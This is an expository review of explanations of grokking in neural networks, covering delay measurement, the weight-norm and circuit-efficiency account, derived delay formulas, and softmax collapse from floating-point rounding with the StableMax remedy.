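# Explanations of grokking that do not rest on weight norm

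## What grokking is and how it is measured

Grokking is when a neural network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, often suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), a group at OpenAI, introduced the name and the first examples in *Grokking*, where they trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one hour past a full turn. The whole table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and was tested on the other half. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

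The network answered almost every training entry correctly after fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen entries stayed barely above the chance rate of about 1 in 97 for roughly 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then began to climb, and it was close to perfect shortly before the millionth step. The plateau is the period when training accuracy is high but test accuracy remains poor. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing.

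The time a network takes to generalize depends strongly on the amount of training data. On another table, the products of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of entries in the training set. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some tables, the network never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized the training set, even when that set held 95% of the table.

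Later experiments have used a second run as a template. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind today's language models) on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model fitted these pairs quickly and generalized after around 10,000 steps. Grokking interests people who study the insides of networks because they can work out the finished mechanism and then trace how it formed before the behavior changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call grokking the setting where researchers have done this most completely.

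Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but they had to shrink the training sets and start from unusually large weights, and the effect was usually milder.

### Loss, accuracy and the training step

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. For each input it puts out one raw score per possible answer. These scores are the logits, 97 of them in the division task, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the correct class y:

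$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y$$

A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6. Certainty in the right answer gives zero.

Training lowers the average loss on the training set without using accuracy, and loss can change while accuracy stays the same. With two classes and a correct logit that is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.00005. If the incorrect logit were higher by 1 instead, the same multiplication would raise the loss from 1.3 to 10. A network that becomes more confident in all its answers can therefore lower its training loss and raise its test loss without changing any of them. In the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

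Some experiments instead use mean squared error, the average squared difference between the outputs and the target numbers. If the targets are continuous, researchers must define what counts as a correct prediction before they can measure accuracy. For one task, Liu and colleagues required an error below 0.01.

Gradient descent, the basic training rule, moves the parameters θ a small step against the gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Each update is θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. When each step uses the whole training set, as in the addition run, one step is one epoch, a full pass through the data.

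Most of the arithmetic experiments use a refinement called Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). It keeps a moving average of the gradient and another of its square, separately for each parameter:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}}$$

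The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) gives the usual values as 0.9 for β₁, 0.999 for β₂ and 10⁻⁸ for ε_Adam. The division makes the size of a step nearly independent of the size of the gradient. If every gradient shrinks a thousandfold, the numerator and denominator eventually shrink by the same factor, so the step stays about as large as before until the square root gets down to the size of ε_Adam. This matters after a network has fitted its data, when gradients are tiny.

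Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, with strength λ. AdamW, introduced in Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), does this separately by subtracting ηλθ after the Adam update, where η is the learning rate and θ the parameters. The addition run used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay reduced every weight by 0.1% per step, and a weight with no gradient updates would have halved in about 700 steps. An older method adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights to the loss. This is equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so parameters with a history of large gradients shrink less.

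The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the parameters, though definitions vary a little. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) includes the weight matrices but not the biases, the constants that each layer adds, because its weight decay does not act on the biases.

Computers do these calculations in floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.00000012. Adding a number much smaller than that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax adds exponentials of very different sizes, and once the correct logit is far enough above the others, their exponentials are too small to change the computed sum. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call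 this error softmax collapse and hold it responsible for runs that never grok.

### Measuring the delay

The simplest way to measure the delay is to count the steps from when training accuracy reaches one threshold to when test accuracy reaches another. Truong and colleagues use thresholds of 99% for training and 90% for test. Liu and colleagues use 95% for both, and Power and colleagues waited for 99%. Delays from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable, though the choice of threshold makes little difference when accuracy rises steeply.

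In the division run, test accuracy began to rise near step 100,000 and levelled off near step 1,000,000. Measured in steps, the rise was gradual and took up most of the run. It looks like a jump in the published plot because the time axis is logarithmic.

A more careful method comes from Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, who fit the same S-shaped curve to the training and the test accuracy:

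$$A(t) = a\,\mathrm{erf}\big(s\,(t - t^*)\big) + b$$

Here erf is the error function, t* is the time at which accuracy is halfway up, s is the steepness of the rise, and a and b set its height. The relative gap is t* for the test curve divided by t* for the training curve, minus one, and the relative sharpness is the test steepness divided by the training steepness. Using ratios prevents a network that learns everything slowly from being counted as a strong case of grokking. In both a linear model and a small network that had to find the parity of a few bits (whether the number of ones is odd) among random distractors, a longer relative gap went with a gentler rise, so the length of the delay and the suddenness of the rise are separate quantities.

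Grokking can be measured in accuracy or in loss. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) distinguishes the two and studies loss, because that is what the network trains on. In grokking in loss, the training loss falls at first while the test loss stays flat or rises, and the test loss falls only later. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) uses both measures. It defines memorization as the first time the training loss falls below a small threshold, and grokking as the first time after that when test accuracy passes a high threshold. This definition deliberately names no mechanism, which is useful because researchers disagree about the mechanism.

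Measurements taken inside a network at the moment of grokking can be a poor description of the solution it ends up with. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its input symbols. On modular arithmetic, the effective rank kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after test accuracy had risen. In a simple feed-forward network, its value at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value.

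### Three claims about the weights

Discussions of grokking often run together three claims:

1. Grokking needs weight decay.
2. Grokking needs the weight norm to fall.
3. The weight norm sets the length of the delay.

They are logically independent enough that a rival explanation may deny one and accept another, and several do.

Grokking does not always require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their addition networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning any added pressure toward simpler solutions. But the original division network grokked using Adam with no weight decay, a setting Power and colleagues chose to show how late generalization can begin. Part of the difference is probably the amount of data. The division network trained on half its table and the addition network on less than a third, and Prieto and colleagues note that grokking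 can happen without regularization when the training set is large enough. The narrower claim that some tasks with little data need regularization still holds. In the paper by Power and colleagues, which was the first on grokking, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training.

Requiring the weight norm to fall is different from requiring weight decay, because the norm can fall without it. Liu and colleagues argue that a network whose weights start out too large must come down to a middle range of norms before it generalizes. They also saw grokking on molecules without weight decay, and inferred that some implicit pressure in training had the same effect. Prieto and colleagues found a direct counterexample to the claim that the norm has to fall. They changed the loss function to avoid rounding errors, used no regularization, and got grokking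 on standard tasks while the weight norm rose substantially.

Truong and colleagues held the weight norm at a chosen value throughout training. Their networks grokked at every norm in the main range they tested, so the norm did not have to fall, but the time they took to grok grew exponentially with the norm imposed. They conclude that grokking doesn't require any particular norm but that the norm sets the delay, at least in networks without layers that rescale the signal.

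Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a model simple enough to solve by hand groks without weight decay (λ = 0). When there are fewer uninformative inputs than training examples, adding more weight decay unexpectedly lengthens the delay, and too much keeps test accuracy from ever reaching its target. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the delay shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. Both results can be right about their own systems, so general claims about how weight decay affects grokking call for caution.

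### Three things to explain

One puzzle about the curve is why test performance is poor after the network has fitted its training data. Many functions agree on the same 4,656 division problems and disagree on the rest, so a bad fit is easy to find. But the network can also represent a good fit, and with more data it learns one almost directly, so something about small training sets must make the bad fit faster to reach. Gning and Dohmatob emphasize this puzzle. Researchers had studied long plateaus in training error well before 2022, and grokking differs in that test results stay bad while training results are already good. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, fitting the data, learning the useful feature and generalizing are three separate events. When the number of uninformative inputs is close to the number of training examples, the network can have learned the feature almost completely and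 still miss its accuracy target, because leftover noise drowns out the feature.

Test performance can keep improving after the training loss is near zero, when the loss does little to change the network. Weight decay may drive this improvement by shrinking the memorizing part of the network once a general solution with smaller weights exists. The small remaining gradient may also drive it by slowly building new features, which is the change from lazy to rich training in Kumar and colleagues' title. Explaining this later improvement does not necessarily explain why the network memorized first.

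The improvement may look sudden because it is measured by accuracy. An answer counts as wrong until the correct logit exceeds all the others, so a smooth change inside the network can flip many answers at about the same time. Amir constructs a family of models, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and proves that the delay grows without limit while the rise in accuracy from zero to one becomes instantaneous. The expected loss on new data hardly changes during that rise, and the models' features never change. However, Barez and colleagues, who study sudden changes in neural networks generally, report that some also show up in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and in the networks' internal representations.

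## The weight-norm explanation

In the best-known explanation of grokking, a network can fit its training data in two ways. It can memorize the answers, which requires large weights, or learn a general rule, which works with smaller weights but takes longer to learn. The network therefore memorizes first. Weight decay then shrinks the weights, and the general rule gradually replaces memorization because it fits the training data equally well with a smaller norm.

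### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Much of the evidence for this picture comes from Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how their addition network computes its answers. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle ω_k a, where ω_k = 2πk/113. The network combines the angles of a and b with trigonometric identities such as

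$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

The logit for each candidate answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of cosines:

$$z_c \approx \sum_k A_k \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For other values of c, the waves are out of step and largely cancel. The main network used five frequencies, and this sum accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

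After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while loss and accuracy look flat. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the five frequencies. It falls as the general circuit, the part of the network that does the clock arithmetic, starts to work. Excluded loss is the training loss after deleting only those five. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

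Training had three phases. During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss both fell while restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights fell smoothly. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and test loss suddenly fell. The general circuit was in place well before the network generalized, and test performance jumped when the network lost its memorized answers.

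The falling weights in this run are only correlational evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a run without weight decay, in which excluded loss never rose, suggesting that the circuit did not form. So weight decay seems to help build the general solution as well as clear away the memorized one. Other kinds of regularization complicate this. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at each of two settings. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did, although it too pushes weights toward zero. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay and dropout both spread a computation over many neurons, as the clock arithmetic requires, while the absolute-value penalty concentrates it in a few.

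### Why the general solution is cheaper

The weight-norm explanation needs a reason why a general rule would require smaller weights than memorization. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. Even after a network gets every training example right, larger logits still reduce the loss, so the loss gradient pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down, until the two balance. A more efficient circuit reduces the loss more per unit of norm, so it ends up stronger.

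They make this exact in a simplified model. Suppose circuit i contributes to the logits with strength s_i and needs norm P_i when its strength is 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength s_i needs norm s_i^{1/κ}P_i. Training then minimizes

$$\text{cross-entropy}\Big(\sum_i s_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \big(s_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\big)^2$$

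where C_i stands for the logits of circuit i at strength 1. If all the circuits give the same logits on the training examples, the first term depends only on their total strength, and the second determines how they share it. Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes everything. When κ is below 2, the best split is

$$s_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

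With κ = 1.2, for example, a general circuit that needs half the norm of a memorizing one ends up eight times as strong. This ratio does not depend on the strength of weight decay, λ, as long as λ is above zero.

Efficiency explains where training ends but not why generalization is delayed. The delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. They made each strength the product of two numbers. The gradient on one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value makes the strength grow slowly. With a slow, efficient general table, the simulation showed grokking. The general table began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing one as the total norm fell. When they made the general table less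 efficient, it never grew. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but Varma and colleagues built the slowness in by hand and leave open why general circuits develop slowly in real networks.

The amount of training data matters because memorization requires a larger weight norm with every added example, while a general rule already gives the right answer for a new example and needs no increase. With very few examples memorization should need the smaller norm, and with many the general rule should, so in between there is a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Nanda and colleagues had a similar idea, and their results with other moduli fit it. Networks trained modulo 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 examples, generalized immediately.

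Varma and colleagues measured how much weight norm memorizing and general networks need on addition modulo 113. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorize. They used large training sets to get networks with only the general circuit, and checked that clock arithmetic accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples in memorizing networks but not in general ones. This is good evidence for the central premise, provided that memorizing random answers takes about as much norm as memorizing real ones. But the norm needed also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less than general ones.

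### Starting with weights that are too large

Liu and colleagues describe the same competition using only the norm, not circuits. They trained networks with the norm held fixed at different values and recorded each network's training and test loss. Plotted against the norm, training loss was typically L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above a threshold. Test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at a middle value w_c. At norms above w_c, a network can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on new data.

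A network that starts at a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly finds a nearby fit. The gradient of the loss is then almost zero, so weight decay is nearly the only thing that still moves the weights. With time t measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the norm w shrinks exponentially, and a short calculation gives the delay:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\lambda w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w(t) = w_0 e^{-\lambda t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

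Halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay, while doubling the starting norm adds only (ln 2)/λ. The estimate assumes that the direction of the weights adjusts as fast as their norm shrinks.

To test it, Liu and colleagues trained a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network from 100 examples. They started the student with weights twice the usual size and varied λ from 0.03 to 1. The time to fit the training examples did not depend on λ, but the time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ, as the formula requires. Students that started at half the usual size generalized quickly at every λ they tried, including zero.

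This does not yet explain why arithmetic networks grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. If it represents the numbers 0 to p − 1 randomly, the later layers must sort roughly p² pairs, but if the representation is orderly, they only have to sort about p sums. The network therefore needs smaller weights once its representation is orderly, and the norm that suited the early representation is too large. In their arithmetic runs, the norm rose far above its starting value during memorization and fell below it when the network generalized. Varma and colleagues accept that a large starting norm can cause the delay with images or text, but they expect the slow learning in arithmetic to have another cause.

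### Proofs of a fast fit and a slow drift

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) proves versions of this explanation for idealized training of networks with large starting weights and small weight decay. An implicit bias is training's tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. Early on, the large weights keep the network in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a linear model on the features it started with. On some tasks, the resulting fit to the training data generalizes badly. Later, weight decay moves the network toward a solution with the smallest norm or, in classification, the largest margin between right and wrong answers for a given norm. If the starting weights are α times a fixed size, weight decay alone takes a time of about (ln α)/λ to shrink them to that size, so the early bias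 should give way to the late one around then. The estimate by Liu and colleagues has the same form.

Lyu and colleagues note that two effects other than weight decay can also produce a late bias, though perhaps with a less sudden transition. Gradient descent can enlarge margins by itself, and it can drift toward flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change it less.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, follow the weights after the fit. When λ is small, training first moves quickly to the set of weights with zero training loss. On that set the loss has no gradient, so weight decay determines what happens next. Decay pulls straight toward zero, which would usually take the network off the set, but the loss immediately pushes it back. Only the part of the pull that lies along the set remains. In slow time s = λt, the motion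 is

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = -\Pi_\theta\,\theta, \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = -2\,\lVert\Pi_\theta\,\theta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

where Π_θ keeps only the directions along the set. The norm can only fall during this phase, and the phase takes a time of order 1/λ. Because the loss cancels part of the pull, the norm usually falls more slowly than under decay alone.

A falling norm improves test accuracy only if solutions with small norms generalize, which depends on the task. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that they do for modular addition. For any fixed share of the table in the training set, the accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as the table grows. The same holds for every finite abelian group, a family of operations much like modular addition. The proof applies to networks that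 have reached the minimum norm, which real training may not do. On tables filled at random, subject only to each symbol appearing once in every row and column, no learning method can do well from the observed entries alone, so a smaller norm does not help.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the slow decay into a formula and test it in 293 runs. The derivation takes a few lines. After the fit, suppose the gradient is zero, so that each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm V then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. If the network generalizes when V has fallen from V_mem, its value at the fit, to V_post, its value after grokking, the number of steps T is

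$$V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda T} = V_{\text{post}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

The published law gives T only up to a constant factor, as order (1/ηλ) ln(V_mem/V_post), and replaces ηλ with a measured rate for AdamW. In the main runs, that rate was 0.0014 per step. Decay alone would shrink the squared norm at about 0.002 per step, so the measured rate is slower than pure decay, as the analysis by Boursier and colleagues suggests it should be. Truong and colleagues instead compare the measured rate with the nominal ηλ of 0.001 and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage.

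The most informative test is a sweep of weight decay on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each value. The last column gives the rescaled delay, λT/ln(V_mem/V_post), which should be constant if the formula fully accounts for the delay.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Rescaled delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
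| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | about 0 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

With η = 0.001, pure decay gives a rescaled delay of 500, and the four measured values average 509, which is impressive for a calculation with no fitted constant. But the values fall steadily, by about 30% over a tenfold range of λ. The logarithm does not help here either, since multiplying the delay by λ alone gives roughly 1,210, 1,260, 1,070 and 990, which is more nearly constant. So the sweep supports the 1/λ part of the formula better than the norm ratio.

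The runs outside this range provide less evidence than they appear to. At λ = 0.01, the formula implies a delay of over 100,000 steps, but Truong and colleagues stopped after 15,000, so the formula would not lead us to expect grokking in those runs. At λ = 2, strong decay kept the norm low from the beginning, and V was about 600 both when the networks fit their training data and after grokking, so the formula implies no delay. Three runs nevertheless generalized only after more than 40,000 steps, which contradicts the formula unless those runs were equally slow to fit their training data.

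Changing the modulus is a better test of the norm ratio, and the results are mixed. Between moduli 53 and 127, the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585 as the ratio V_mem/V_post shrank, and across 49 runs the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. But the delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the logarithm of the ratio fell by a factor of only 1.7. The formula fits changes in the learning rate less well. Cutting η from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make grokking take about ten times as long, but the mean rose 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to 100,350. When used at the time of the fit to forecast the delay, the formula had an average error of 35% over 60 runs with identical settings and overestimated the delay in 57 of them.

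Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar law exactly for linear models and identifies which part of the norm matters. Some changes to the weights leave every training prediction as it was but alter predictions on new inputs. The loss does not act along these directions, so errors there disappear only as fast as weight decay shrinks them. Other changes alter no prediction at all, and shrinking the weights along those lowers the norm without improving anything. For training with momentum β, which carries over a share β of each update to the next, the delay is

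$$T \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\text{size of the harmful part at the start}}{\text{size at which it no longer matters}}$$

On modular addition, the measured delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. Kim lists several things the mechanism does not explain, including grokking without weight decay, the creation of new features and the sudden jump in accuracy.

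### What this view predicts and its rivals do not

The efficiency argument implies that grokking can reverse, whereas most explanations of grokking cover only why generalization comes late. If a network has grokked and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorization becomes the more efficient solution again, and weight decay should bring it back. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until they generalized perfectly, then continued on a small part of it. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but below a certain number of examples test accuracy fell almost to zero. Networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but here the smaller set contained only examples the networks had already seen.

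The argument also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect the dataset size at which the collapse occurs, because λ drops out of the comparison between circuits. The curves for different values of λ almost coincided, as they did on most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks that Varma and colleagues tried. One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With modulus 53, their networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. The stronger decay may simply have sped up grokking enough for it to happen before training ended.

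Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might generalize late but only partly. The theory allows this semi-grokking but doesn't require it, since one circuit could still dominate. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Many others paused at that level. One run reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. The critical size was also less definite than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and therefore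 the critical size.

A riskier prediction is that the norm should be higher when the network fits its training data than after it generalizes. Truong and colleagues present this as a theorem for training with weight decay, but their proof assumes that the excess norm is what keeps test loss high, so it cannot rule out delays with other causes. They also trained 15 networks to find the parity of three bits hidden among others. The norm rose, and generalization was not delayed, as the theorem requires when the norm does not fall. But other networks have grokked while their norm grew or, as in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, stayed fixed.

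Grokking without any weight decay is the hardest case for the efficiency argument, and Varma and colleagues say it makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself puts some pressure on the network toward efficient circuits, in addition to the pressure from weight decay. The delay would then lengthen as λ falls but remain finite at λ = 0, whereas a delay proportional to 1/λ would become infinite.

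## Rounding error in the loss function

Many networks that grok with weight decay never generalize without it. The weight-norm explanation is that, without weight decay, nothing pushes these networks away from memorization. Prieto and colleagues argue that many of them would generalize without weight decay if rounding errors in the loss did not stop their training progress before then.

Prieto and colleagues make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that grokking often fails without regularization because of softmax collapse, a rounding error that makes the loss exactly zero. The second is that grokking is delayed because a network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. They call this naive loss minimization and argue that it also produces the large logits that lead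 to collapse.

### How the loss becomes exactly zero

Whether the loss collapses depends on the logit margin m, which is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the correct logit gives everything in terms of m:

$$m = z_y - \log\sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k}, \qquad p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

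$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

In exact arithmetic, the loss approaches zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it. But a computer has to add e^(−m) to 1, and the sum rounds to 1 when e^(−m) is small enough. The computed loss is then log 1 = 0, and the computed gradient on the correct logit is 1 − 1 = 0.

Software libraries guard against a different error in the softmax. Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022), in *DeepStability*, give the example of logits 10, 100 and 1000, where the exponentials of the last two are too large for the computer to store. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials prevents this and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It doesn't prevent softmax collapse, because the correct logit then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and the tiny remaining terms can still be lost to rounding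 when they are added to it.

The threshold follows from how finely a format stores numbers near 1. With b significant bits, the next number after 1 is larger by 2^(−(b−1)). Computers round to the nearest number they can store, so adding anything up to half that gap, or 2^(−b), leaves 1 unchanged. Collapse therefore begins when

$$e^{-m} \le 2^{-b} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge b\ln 2$$

| Format | Significant bits | Margin at which the loss collapses |
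|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Some papers give a slightly lower threshold for float32. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) put it at 23 ln 2, or about 16, because they use the whole gap between 1 and the next float32 number as the cutoff instead of half of it. They also measure the difference between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, whereas the margin counts all the wrong logits together. With 113 classes and equal wrong logits, the margin is smaller than that difference by ln 112, or about 4.7.

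Suppose the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. Relative to the correct logit, each wrong one contributes e^(−18) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and together they contribute 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. The margin is 18 − ln 2 ≈ 17.3, which is past the float32 threshold. The true loss is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the true gradient on the correct logit is −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, but Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard library functions return zero for both. The wrong logits keep their gradients of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, because computing those does not depend on the lost digits. The three gradients therefore no longer sum to zero as they should, which can cause loss spikes under Adam.

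### Where collapse stops learning

Prieto and colleagues tested whether collapse stops generalization by training a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. At every epoch they counted the training examples whose loss had collapsed. When the training set was large enough (they used up to 70% of the addition table), test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in float64 delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while using float16, which has 11 significant bits, led to earlier collapse and lower test accuracy.

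This comparison is the best evidence for the first claim, because only the precision of the softmax changes. Collapse also ended generalization under gradient descent with each step divided by the length of the gradient, so the effect isn't specific to Adam.

In another test, Prieto and colleagues took a network that would normally generalize and multiplied its correct logits by zero from epoch 6,000 onward, to remove their gradients. Learning stopped, much as it does in collapse. But the test only roughly imitates collapse, since it also changes the value of the correct logit in the loss.

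With 40% of the table, or about 5,100 training pairs, float64 was not enough. Collapse arrived before test accuracy had improved at all, even at the higher precision. This is the kind of training set for which regularization seems necessary, so the first claim needs other evidence here. Prieto and colleagues got it by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. They call the result StableMax:

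$$\text{StableMax}(z_c) = \frac{s(z_c)}{\sum_k s(z_k)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct class gets a probability of 98%, and the loss is 0.02, compared with 0.00000003 under softmax. For the StableMax loss to fall that low, the logits would have to be about 8,100, −8,100 and −8,100.

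With StableMax and no regularization, the same kind of network grokked when trained on 40% of the table, where ordinary cross-entropy had left it at chance. It also grokked on finding the parity of a few bits hidden among others. The weight norm rose substantially in these runs. After training on modular addition, the output layer used only a few frequencies, like the clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues found. Prieto and colleagues call this result superficial, but it suggests that a network can build such a structure without weight decay to clear away memorization.

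Other ways of limiting the logits gave mixed results. Adding a penalty on logit size to the loss produced grokking. Dividing the logits by 100,000 before the softmax only postponed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, prevented collapse but kept the network from generalizing fully.

### Is rounding the only obstacle?

StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic, so its success does not show that rounding alone was the problem. Under ordinary cross-entropy the gradient shrinks exponentially with the margin, but under StableMax it shrinks only as a power of the logits. Even without rounding errors, a network trained with StableMax would therefore keep getting a useful gradient long after an ordinary one had almost none. StableMax also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, from 69.3% to 65.9%.

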